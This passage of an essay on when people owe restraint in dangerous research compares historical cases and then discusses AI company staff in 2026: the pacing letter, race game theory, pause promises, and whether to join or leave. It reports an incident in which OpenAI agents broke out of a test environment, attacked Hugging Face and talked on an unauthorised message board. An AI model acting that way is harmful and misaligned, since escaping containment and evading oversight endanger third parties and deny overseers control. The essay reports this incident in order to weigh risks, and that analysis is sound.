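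Warnings and conferences do not bind any laboratory. Nobody yet knows how to make a mirror bacterium, so nobody has had to refuse to make one. As the technology improves, more laboratories will be able to try, and one that underestimates the danger could go ahead without the others.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Who could do the work | Rivalry between states | Whether others could see a breach | Rules from outside | Result |
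|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | Two groups for the key experiment | Strong, with Germany outside the plan | Yes, but only after publication | None | Failed within weeks |
| Fission results, 1940 | Several American laboratories | Strong, with Germany outside the plan | Yes, before publication | Review by Breit's committee | Secrecy held in the United States |
| Hydrogen bomb | The United States and the Soviet Union | Strong | A test, but not most of the preparation | None against building it | Both countries built it |
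| Recombinant DNA | A growing number of laboratories | Weak | Mostly through publication | US funding rules in 1976 | Work paused, then resumed with safeguards |
| Missile defence | Thousands of scientists, in and outside universities | Strong | Partly, through grants | None against taking part | Programme continued |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Little so far | Partly, if suppliers screened orders for DNA | Proposals only | Nobody has built one |

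The number of capable parties does not by itself explain these results. Having fewer parties should make restraint easier, yet two groups failed to agree in 1939 and many more laboratories apparently did agree in 1974. One difference was that leading users of the DNA technique asked others to join their pause, while the request to Joliot came from refugees. Fermi, who had more influence, had not mentioned it.

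The size of the request mattered too. The 1974 pause covered a few types of experiment for a limited time, and Breit asked authors to delay publication but let them keep the credit. Opponents of the hydrogen bomb asked their government to renounce a weapon forever, perhaps without any promise from its rival.

Rivalry between states encouraged scientists to hold back in one case and to take part in another. In 1940, fear of Germany persuaded American physicists to keep secrets, because secrecy hurt Germany and did little harm to their own side. Ten years later, fear of the Soviet Union led Bethe and others to help build a weapon they thought should not exist. The success of secrecy in 1940 is therefore poor evidence that rivals can agree not to build something.

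Detecting a breach helps only if someone can still respond. When anyone could read the French paper in April 1939, its findings could no longer be kept secret. Breit's committee saw papers before publication, while there was still time to respond. Fermi and Rabi relied on detecting a foreign test. Most of the work would have been complete by then, but they thought the existing stock of atomic bombs left enough time to react.

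In the two attempts that worked, scientists held back voluntarily, and a body that could maintain or replace their restraint soon took over. This fits the view that would-be participants should seek outside limits as well as refuse to take part. But wide agreement among scientists makes both restraint and rules easier to achieve, so the evidence doesn't show that the rules caused the success.

### The limits of five cases

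Nobody could calculate a reliable success rate from these five cases. Even the number of successes depends on whether Szilard's two attempts count separately and whether a seven-month pause counts as a success. If two of the five succeeded and the five were a random sample of all such attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 5% to 85%. They are not a random sample, because all five involved well-known scientists and left plenty of documents.

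Some of those documents are memories, which can make a story better than what happened. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot in February 1939 that nothing should be published if fission released neutrons. Weart, working from Szilard's papers, describes a more tentative letter, in which Szilard wrote that such steps might be necessary and promised to send a cable if anyone agreed on them. The French published after waiting for weeks without receiving a cable.

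Under questioning in 1954, Oppenheimer said that his committee's opposition to the hydrogen bomb could not have been unqualified and permanent. According to Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, he then conceded that the statement he had signed opposed the programme itself, not only a crash effort.

The largest gap is the decisions to hold back that nobody wrote down. If a biologist thought of building a mirror cell in 2010, decided it was too dangerous and told no one, that decision would not appear in any of these records.

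## What people at AI companies owe before more dangerous systems are built

Nobody has yet built superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The people who might build it can therefore still hold it back, like the director and her engineers. But the leading companies expect to build it partly by automating AI research, which they have already started doing.

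In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. By June, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

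Whether all this is still preparation depends on the harm in question. If a risky project begins with the first act that can itself cause the harm, then a project whose danger is that AI agents escape and attack other systems has already begun. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. The agents did little damage, but they did it during testing, which most people would call preparation.

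If the worry is superintelligence, AI companies are still preparing to build it. Amodei said in November that AI could not yet build its own successors without people but might be able to in the near future. Nobody can say in advance which model will be the first to do this. But each new model has a date when its training starts, so the people involved must decide again each time whether to take part.

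Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. He added that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces his comments.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models, rather than being fixed, and that the right choices can make it very small. He also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The director's project differs in both respects, because everyone knows its risk is 10% and its benefits do not justify that risk.

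If Amodei is right about both the risk and the benefits, careful development may be permissible. But even the lowest estimate Soares mentions, a 2% chance that civilisation collapses, is alarming. If the collapse killed only a tenth of the world's eight billion people, that chance would mean 16 million expected deaths. Hardly any of the people at risk have a say in whether a company takes it.

### The letter of July 2026

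On 28 July 2026, employees of nearly a dozen companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to deliberately set the pace of automated AI development. They reasoned that the world might need more time to deal with new risks, but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

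thezvi thinks they chose the word "pace" well, because "stop" would have lost many signatures. The signers certainly did not agree about slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan is better than panic in a crisis, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

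The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, more than 1,200 a day later, and 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison later recorded the count. On the first evening, Andrew Trask compared the signatures from three companies with the number of LinkedIn users who listed each company as their employer.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
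| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, and they probably understate support among researchers, since the LinkedIn totals also include people in sales or law. Senior people were much more likely than average to sign. Those who did included Amodei, four of his co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google replied only that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely". Gold reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment to CNN. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,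 complained that rival companies' talk was full of "doom".

Nobody who signed the 2026 letter promised to refuse any work, so it differs from a conditional pledge. One reader of thezvi's post argued that employees' letters succeed when they put pressure on managers, citing OpenAI in 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Enough employees were involved to stop the company's work by leaving, and everyone knew it. The 2026 signers addressed their request to a government that does not depend on their labour.

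### "They could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky gave this reply to the letter. In September, after Amodei had called for a slowdown, the former Trump official David Sacks posted a similar challenge. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

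A company can stop its own work. After the July incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training and its work on Astra, its next model. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. The signers did not deny this, but claimed that no company can slow the whole field by itself and that one that tried would lose ground to less careful rivals.

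Both claims can be true, because they concern different projects. Amodei is in the director's position for Anthropic's next model, which he has shown he can delay. For superintelligence, he is more like the head of one of five laboratories that could each run the same project, so if he gives up, the other four can carry on. He can't stop them, which is a good answer to anyone who blames him for the whole race, but it doesn't explain why his own laboratory should carry on too.

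An ordinary employee's position is much closer to that of the engineers. She can't cancel a model or sign an agreement with a rival company, and Sinofsky's "they" hardly describes her. She does control her own work. If she thinks the next model is unjustifiably dangerous, she has the same reasons as the engineers to stay out of it and to find out who else would refuse.

Employees also have less time than the engineers. thezvi warns that employees will probably lose their leverage, perhaps because AI does a growing share of the companies' work. In the earlier example, the director could revive a stalled project 80% of the time by hiring, so a decisive refusal saved 20 lives in expectation. If AI agents could do enough of the missing work to raise that chance to 95%, the same refusal would save only five. If an employee waits until the danger is clearer to refuse, the company may no longer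 need her.

The objection about self-interest applies mainly to executives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that competition while preparing to go public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. A rule that slows every company equally benefits the one in the lead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage.

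Limits on AI could still be good even if an executive supported them for selfish reasons. But a selfish motive would be a good reason to let someone else write the rules, and to ask what the executive is willing to give up before there are any rules.

The economist Christian Catalini, quoted in The Next Web, raised a different problem: "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Amodei partly agrees. He thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones, since otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them.

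Amodei's argument limits how long American companies can wait, but it doesn't justify refusing to wait at all. If they are six months ahead of Chinese companies, then by his argument they could together delay for nearly six months without losing that lead. But they are also racing one another, which is a harder problem. A company that waits six months alone may fall behind an American competitor even if it stays ahead of Chinese companies.

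### Whether asking for outside limits is enough

Asking for outside limits is a form of restraint. It may be one of the best forms available to someone with little power, and it can be the only way to bind a rival who would never agree to hold back. But it doesn't settle what else people owe while they wait for an answer.

The companies need some things that only a government can provide. If competitors agree to slow down together, American courts may treat this as an illegal agreement to restrict output, and Holland & Knight warns that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts also see a role for government because companies want a neutral body to verify that everyone is slowing down.

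Antitrust law covers agreements between competitors and doesn't stop a company from postponing its own training run. Altman said in September that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. So an executive can ask for help with the obligations that require an agreement, but he still has to decide about the rest himself.

Amodei's request also doesn't hand his duty to anyone else unless the government accepts it. This holds even though a government has much more influence over the field than any company, which might seem to help him under Persson and Hedlund's rule that responsibility needs matching influence. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal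 a "Cold War playbook". Later that month, Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The signers can keep trying to persuade both governments, but for now the decision is back with the companies. An engineer who reports a danger to a safety inspector and is told that the laboratory should inspect itself has done something worthwhile, but she still knows about the danger and has to decide what to do about it.

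The most serious worry about the letter is that it postpones action, since its signers asked for tools to use later. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed it, wrote that many experts consider an explosion in AI capabilities plausible within two years. If that happens and the tools take three years to build, they will come too late. Wolfe sensibly concluded that the work is urgent, and he wanted stronger transparency rules first. A signer who expects the danger so soon needs a plan in case the tools are late.

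Some critics think even the tools would be too little. In Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, a writer who used to recommend building a "pause button" now calls it inadequate, because the aim of replacing human labour is itself objectionable. Soares wanted the signers to say that society might need the option to stop before automated research runs out of control. thezvi agreed with the wording but thought too many people would have refused to sign it. Anyone organising restraint faces this trade-off between a strong statement and a widely signed one. A weak statement that a thousand people sign can show them how many colleagues share their worry, which they need to know before they can agree on anything stronger. It becomes an excuse only if they never go on to agree on something stronger.

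### Whether the race justifies going on

The main defence of continuing is that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, argues that holding back does not influence rivals who would go ahead regardless. This is the replaceable engineer's argument applied to a whole company. People who make it usually add that a careful company would build superintelligence more safely than whoever replaced it.

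A simple game shows when the argument works. Suppose two companies are equally likely to win a race to superintelligence. For each company, building it safely and first is worth 1, the other building it safely first is worth 0.5, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If both go on, they hurry, and the risk of catastrophe is 30%. If only one goes on, it can take more time, and the risk is 20%. If both hold back, the result is worth *S*. The table gives one company's expected value in each case.

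| | Rival goes on | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Company goes on | 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Company holds back | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | *S* |

Carlsmith's point is that if the rival will go on whatever happens, a selfish company does better by racing, because only the first column matters. If the risk were the same with one company as with two, holding back would achieve even less, because it would change only who won.

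Axios describes the situation as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off stopping. With these numbers, that is correct if *S* is 0.7, because a company would rather continue alone and get 0.8. But if *S* is 0.9, each company does best by holding back as long as the other does, so each only needs to trust that the other will. In general, a company prefers to hold back with a willing rival if the risk of building alone is greater than 1 − *S*, so building superintelligence alone becomes less attractive the more dangerous it is.

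Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that governments are in this second situation. If superintelligence would be powerful enough to justify a race, they reasoned, the race is also likely to end in war or loss of control of the technology, so both sides should prefer a verified agreement to winning. Their argument depends on both governments believing in the danger, and Trump's reply to Amodei suggests that at least one doesn't believe in it enough.

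Even a selfish company should sometimes stop first. Suppose *S* is 0.9, the rival will certainly race if the company does, and the rival will stop with probability *m* if the company stops. Stopping is then worth 0.9*m* + 0.4(1 − *m*), which exceeds the 0.525 from racing if *m* is above 0.25. A company that minds losing only a little should stop even if the rival never will. With the risks above, this applies if the company values the rival's success at 0.78 or more, instead of 0.5.

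Amodei's own account of Anthropic suggests that *m* is not zero. He calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which its safety practices attract recruits and rivals then copy those practices. In September he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and the same weekend Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too. It would be odd if rivals copied Anthropic's other precautions but never its delays. Amodei could reply that a company loses little by letting evaluators in but loses customers by delaying, and that Chinese companies don't compete for the same recruits. Both replies are reasonable, and together they suggest that *m* is lower for long delays than for short ones.

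The numbers in the table measure what the company wants, which may differ from what the people at risk want. Someone who doesn't care which company wins will mainly notice that the risk is 30% if both continue and 20% if one stops. For her, a company that stops alone removes a third of the danger, even though its own score falls from 0.525 to 0.4. Executives who say they would lose too much by stopping may be counting only their company's losses.

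People might care who wins the race if one competitor is an authoritarian state or is careless. Suppose the careful company's system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its rival's 40%. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 30%. If the careful company dropped out and the rival slowed down enough to reduce its risk to 25%, dropping out would be safer. If the rival's risk fell only to 35%, staying in would be safer. So the argument for racing needs evidence about how much more careful the company is than its rivals and how much its presence hurries them. An executive's confidence in his own carefulness is weak evidence, because the heads of rival companies are presumably confident in theirs too.

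In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace complained that people who worried about AI had hardly considered slowing it down. She pointed out that societies have held back many technologies that seemed valuable, including human cloning, geoengineering and much of nuclear power. She also questioned the comparison with an arms race, because winning is worth little if the winner loses control of what it has built. She thought people often dismissed every form of slowing down by showing that a worldwide ban was unrealistic, although there are many less drastic options.

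Her examples show that commercial value and technical feasibility are not enough to make a technology inevitable. The comparison with AI has an obvious weakness, because few companies ever expected to earn trillions of dollars from cloning people, and the scientists who paused recombinant DNA research had no rival state to fear. Still, events since then have supported her complaint. In 2023 many people regarded a slowdown as a fantasy, and Amodei writes that a slowdown made little sense then because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. By September 2026, he, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed one, within about nine hours of each other.

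None of this justifies an employee in joining a race that her company shouldn't be in. Her work may be justified if the company's participation makes the world safer. Otherwise, even though rivals exist, she is in the same position as the replaceable engineer, contributing to a danger that might have arisen without her.

### What would make the companies stop

Anyone who continues with a dangerous project because it might turn out to be safe should be able to say what would change her mind. The director, for example, could name in advance the test results that would make her cancel.

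OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk, at which the company has promised to pause development until it can build better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the July incident may have crossed that threshold, but by the end of the month OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. The company did lock away the unreleased model involved and, to its credit, pause some work. But a condition for pausing is much less useful to other people if the company alone decides when it has been met and can leave the question unanswered.

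Anthropic's conditions are less specific. In June it offered to slow down if every rival did the same. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* called this a promise that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. In November, while rejecting a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

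This is hard to fault as a principle, and it goes further than the June offer because it isn't conditional on rivals. But it depends on a belief that no outsider can inspect. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei explains neither why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely nor why he would notice if it couldn't. The company also has strong financial reasons not to notice. thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, which would at least show how much of Amodei's objection to a pause is about rivals.

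Since July, the companies have made several more definite promises.

| Date in 2026 | Promise | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees | Anthropic, then OpenAI |
| 29 September | Set up internal controls and audits, with an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia |
| 30 November | Wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve later ones | Anthropic |
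| 30 November | Start training the next model in January instead of November, or later if safety work is unfinished | Anthropic |

None of these promises is legally binding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the September agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. The companies seem to have only partly kept the first promise. thezvi writes that they have let evaluators in but without the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

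The training delay looks like the most substantial of these steps. The Straits Times reports that during the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The company said that no incident had forced the decision. Companies ought to show this kind of restraint before a project starts, and Anthropic's work during the delay answers the old question of what anyone would do with extra time.

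Outsiders cannot verify the dates, however. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training begins. The blogger accepts that the company probably did delay something, because it had mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay affected a future product but did not affect current sales, and Anthropic meanwhile released new models on 22 September and 9 November.

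The 14-day wait is harder to defend as a serious limit. Amodei recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he thinks appropriate for everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver ought to stop. Häggström supposes there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days in total, while the waits Amodei wants Congress to impose would add 12 to 18 months.

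Amodei calls Anthropic's 14-day wait an experiment and a first small step, and says it may get longer. A company acting alone has some reason to accept a shorter wait than it would under a law that bound its rivals. But Amodei has argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. If that is true, Anthropic could wait considerably longer than 14 days without losing much.

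An outside evaluator with full access could check whether Anthropic waits as promised and whether its safety work is ready in January. But none of these promises gives an evaluator the power to postpone a training run, so if the evaluators and the chief executive disagree about whether the next model is safe enough to start training, the chief executive decides.

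## Whether joining or staying to make a project safer is justified

Suppose the director offers a job to a safety engineer. If the project runs, having her on the team would cut the chance that it kills 1,000 people from 10% to 8%. She thinks the project should not run, but she cannot stop it. If it will run whatever she does, taking the job would save 20 lives in expectation.

People who worry about AI face a similar choice when a leading company offers them work. They will not decide whether the next model goes ahead, but they may be able to make it less dangerous.

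### The case for joining

In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith set out the case for joining when he left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He estimated a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and similar companies are building will destroy humanity's future. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser world would forbid all of them, including Anthropic, from trying to build superintelligence with current knowledge. He also thinks AI's benefits do not currently justify the risk, so the only good reason to build superintelligence now would be that somebody else will do it anyway.

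He joined because he expected his own work to help. His job was to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He himself objected that most of the danger he worries about comes from AIs that disobey such a document, however good it is. He gave that objection some weight but thought the work was worth trying, and he also wanted to see how an AI company works in practice.

A person can consistently join a project they would like to forbid. For example, a sailor who thinks a ferry is unfit to sail may still be right to go aboard and check the lifeboats if the ferry will sail with or without him. But if the captain would not sail until someone had checked them, the sailor who does so is helping to make the voyage happen.

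### Three separate tests

Carlsmith first considers whether Anthropic does more good than harm. He thinks it probably does, because a leading company can study the most capable models, show the public how they misbehave and support regulation, and he considers Anthropic unusually likely to do these things. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he points out that a fair comparison must also include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and he is less sure of the answer than he would like to be.

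He then asks whether one particular person's work does more good than harm. This matters more to him than the first test, because he knows people who he thinks do good at institutions much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. But he admits that an employee should expect, by default, to strengthen whatever the institution already does. A recruiter at a harmful company helps it do more harm, even if she is kind and honest. Anyone who claims to be an exception has to explain how the effect of her own work differs from the institution's, and allow for the chance that she is flattering herself.

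Even work that does good overall might be wrong, so Carlsmith's last test is whether it is permissible. He relies mostly on intuition here and does not argue in detail. It seems fairly clear to him that some of the people he knows are right to do safety work at AI companies.

Whether taking a job on the project is permissible depends partly on whether the job is to reduce the danger or to create it. The director's safety engineer reduces a risk that other people impose, whereas an engineer who builds the project helps to impose it. The 1,000 people could still complain about the builder's part in this even if she gave half her salary to a hospital that saved more lives than she endangered.

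If every researcher who worries about AI joins a company, few will be left to check the companies from outside. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic already employs a large share of these researchers and that he is adding to the problem. The people who join will also tend to be those who expect to achieve the most there, so a safety team may overrate its own value even if every member judges honestly, as with the unilateralist's curse.

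### The case for leaving

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the race to force companies to cut corners, so his objection was partly to something that had not happened yet.

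He also appealed to researchers at other companies, asking whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). An employee could call for different conditions without resigning.

Two of his colleagues agreed with much of what he wrote and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that developers continue because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals. He said he stays because "I hope my work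 will reduce the chance" of such an outcome, as TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports.

Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low but fears what AI will become once it improves itself. If he is right, his colleagues are preparing something dangerous but have not yet built it, so he can stay for now and still leave in time. This position is reasonable as long as he can recognise when that changes.

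Coxon had stayed despite earlier doubts. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a friend once tried to talk him out of working on pretraining because it might be dangerous for the world. He carried on, assuming that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary.

His resignation seems to have achieved a good deal. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention to AI risks in the following days, which grew when the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown.

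The next person to resign cannot count on the same result. Fortune (2026) points out that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, and attributes the different result mainly to the post's reach and to political conditions. Coxon's warning was also harder to dismiss because Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed parts of it. If everyone who shared his fears had already left, nobody inside could have confirmed them.

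### Making a project safer may also make it happen sooner

Some critics say that safety-minded staff have brought dangerous AI closer. Their main example is Dario Amodei's work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. In 2017 he and several colleagues published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. He wanted to try it on a language model good enough to discuss human values, and this was one reason for building larger models. The journalist Karen Hao reports that he argued for scaling them up as fast as possible but not releasing them immediately. He wanted to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips at once, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot.

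OpenAI's lead did not last. GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and researchers at Google and Meta began asking for the same. The training method, which began as safety research, helped turn these models into products people would pay for.

Amodei's defenders can reply that somebody else would soon have built large language models. Hao doubts it, because Google's leaders and Chinese investors did not commit serious money until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nobody can know for certain, and OpenAI's other leaders also wanted to build GPT-3, so it would be unfair to blame the safety-minded staff for the whole acceleration. But the episode is good evidence that people can underestimate how much their own work speeds up a field.

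The director's safety engineer could make the same mistake. Suppose the project has only an 80% chance of running without her, so that the expected number of deaths is 80. If she joins and nothing else changes, the lower risk reduces that to 64. But her presence may reassure the director, or she may solve a problem that was holding up the work. If the project is then certain to run, the expected number of deaths returns to 80, the same as if she had not joined.

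If her work cuts the risk by a fraction *a*, joining helps only if it increases the chance that the project runs by a smaller fraction than *a*/(1 − *a*). She would cut the risk by a fifth, so she breaks even if joining makes the project a quarter more likely to run. Her effect on that chance depends on the type of safety work. Research that makes a model reliable enough to sell is much more likely to speed a company up than research that exposes the model's faults.

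### Lending the company a good name

A well-known critic who takes a job at an AI company may lead other people to trust it more than they should. The physicists who refused money for missile defence similarly worried about lending their universities' names to the programme. Carlsmith responded to this concern by publishing his disagreements. He wrote that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing or playing an important part in human extinction, and that everyone who works there should face this directly.

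Hardly anyone could read that as an advertisement, but far more people will hear that Anthropic employs such researchers than will read what they think of the company. A politician deciding whether to regulate Anthropic may find the hiring reassuring and never come across the essay. Public statements like Hubinger's are a better remedy because they reach some of the same people as the company's publicity.

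Newport also criticises candour in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, finding the replies from those who stayed more shocking than the resignation. It is strange to hear someone calmly give a 10% chance that his industry will kill everyone and then go back to work. Still, if he is going to stay, the public is better off knowing what he thinks. But his honesty does not justify his staying, and he still has to show that his work reduces the danger.

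### Shares and colleagues

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so a researcher who finds that a model is too dangerous to train further may lose money by reporting it. If she owns $3 million in shares and her report lowers their value by 10%, she loses $300,000.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, although he still had some in OpenAI. A commentary in Fortune (2026) praised him for leaving before then because nobody could accuse him of trying to profit from Anthropic's success. Carlsmith planned to accept his shares. He said openly that he gave weight both to the good he could do by donating money and to his own security and the possibility of raising children. He intended to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave and could afford a fall in the shares' value.

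Some Anthropic employees have promised much of their wealth to charity. For relatively early employees, the company adds three dollars for every dollar they give, on up to half of their shares. This makes selfishness less of a worry, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. If the researcher has pledged half of her $3 million in shares and the company also contributes in shares, a 10% fall in the share price costs her chosen charities $600,000. She may find that loss harder to accept than one that affects only her.

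One employee has said that he never notices his shares affecting what he argues for. Critics fairly reply that people are often unaware of what influences them. A better argument for keeping the shares is that an employee who would lose money from a delay may be more persuasive when she asks other shareholders for one. But the public has more reason to trust someone with no financial stake, particularly if her job is to judge whether a model is safe.

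Colleagues may bias a person more than money does. Someone who eats lunch every day with people who believe their company must win the race will probably find that belief more plausible over time. Carlsmith had published his main views before he joined, so any change in them would at least be visible, and he planned to stay in contact with people who disagree. He did not rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right. Once a year, an employee in his position could ask a few outsiders to review her reasons for staying, and listen most carefully to those who would have advised her not to join.

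### What an employee can say

Before Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he and the company agreed that he would need its approval only to write about his own work there. He could publish freely on everything else as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself, though he would keep the communications staff informed. If he could not write as much as he wanted, he would treat this as a strong reason to leave.

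These terms are generous for an employee, but he needs approval to publish on the subject he will have the best evidence about. If he discovered a serious fault in how Anthropic designs Claude's behaviour, the company could delay or prevent publication.

People who leave a project may not be free to criticise it. OpenAI once asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company, and it backed down only after the agreements became public. Before taking a job, it is therefore sensible to settle what one may say about the company.

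Employees can also say a lot without revealing secrets. Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower" because he thinks he only said in public what AI researchers say to one another in private. Anyone who stays could do the same, at some risk to her career.

### Good intentions and foreseeable harm

If someone works hard to elect a politician she believes is honest, and his corruption leads to deaths, she bears some responsibility for helping to put things right. She may not deserve blame, because she had no good reason to expect him to be corrupt. Carlsmith, Hubinger and Marks could not offer that excuse if AI caused a catastrophe, since all three have publicly said that it might. They would have to argue that staying was right despite the risk.

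Many of their colleagues do not expect a catastrophe, and it would be unfair to judge them as if they did. But most people who build advanced AI have heard the arguments that it is dangerous, sometimes from their own chief executive. Someone with unusual power over other people's safety ought to examine those arguments with unusual care, and her sincere belief is a poor excuse if she reached it by avoiding them.

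Being probably right is also not enough. One engineer who works on making Anthropic's models more capable has written that he thinks this reduces the overall risk to humanity, but that there is about a 25% chance it is a terrible and immensely harmful mistake. Suppose his work lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points if he is right and raises it by 0.5 percentage points if he is wrong. The expected change is 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.1, an increase of 0.05 percentage points, even though he is three times as likely to be helping as harming. With these odds, the work lowers the expected risk only if the possible harm is less than three times the possible benefit.

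### When staying holds the project back

Almost anyone can claim to be staying to make a project safer, so outsiders need a way to tell whether the claim is true, and five conditions would help.

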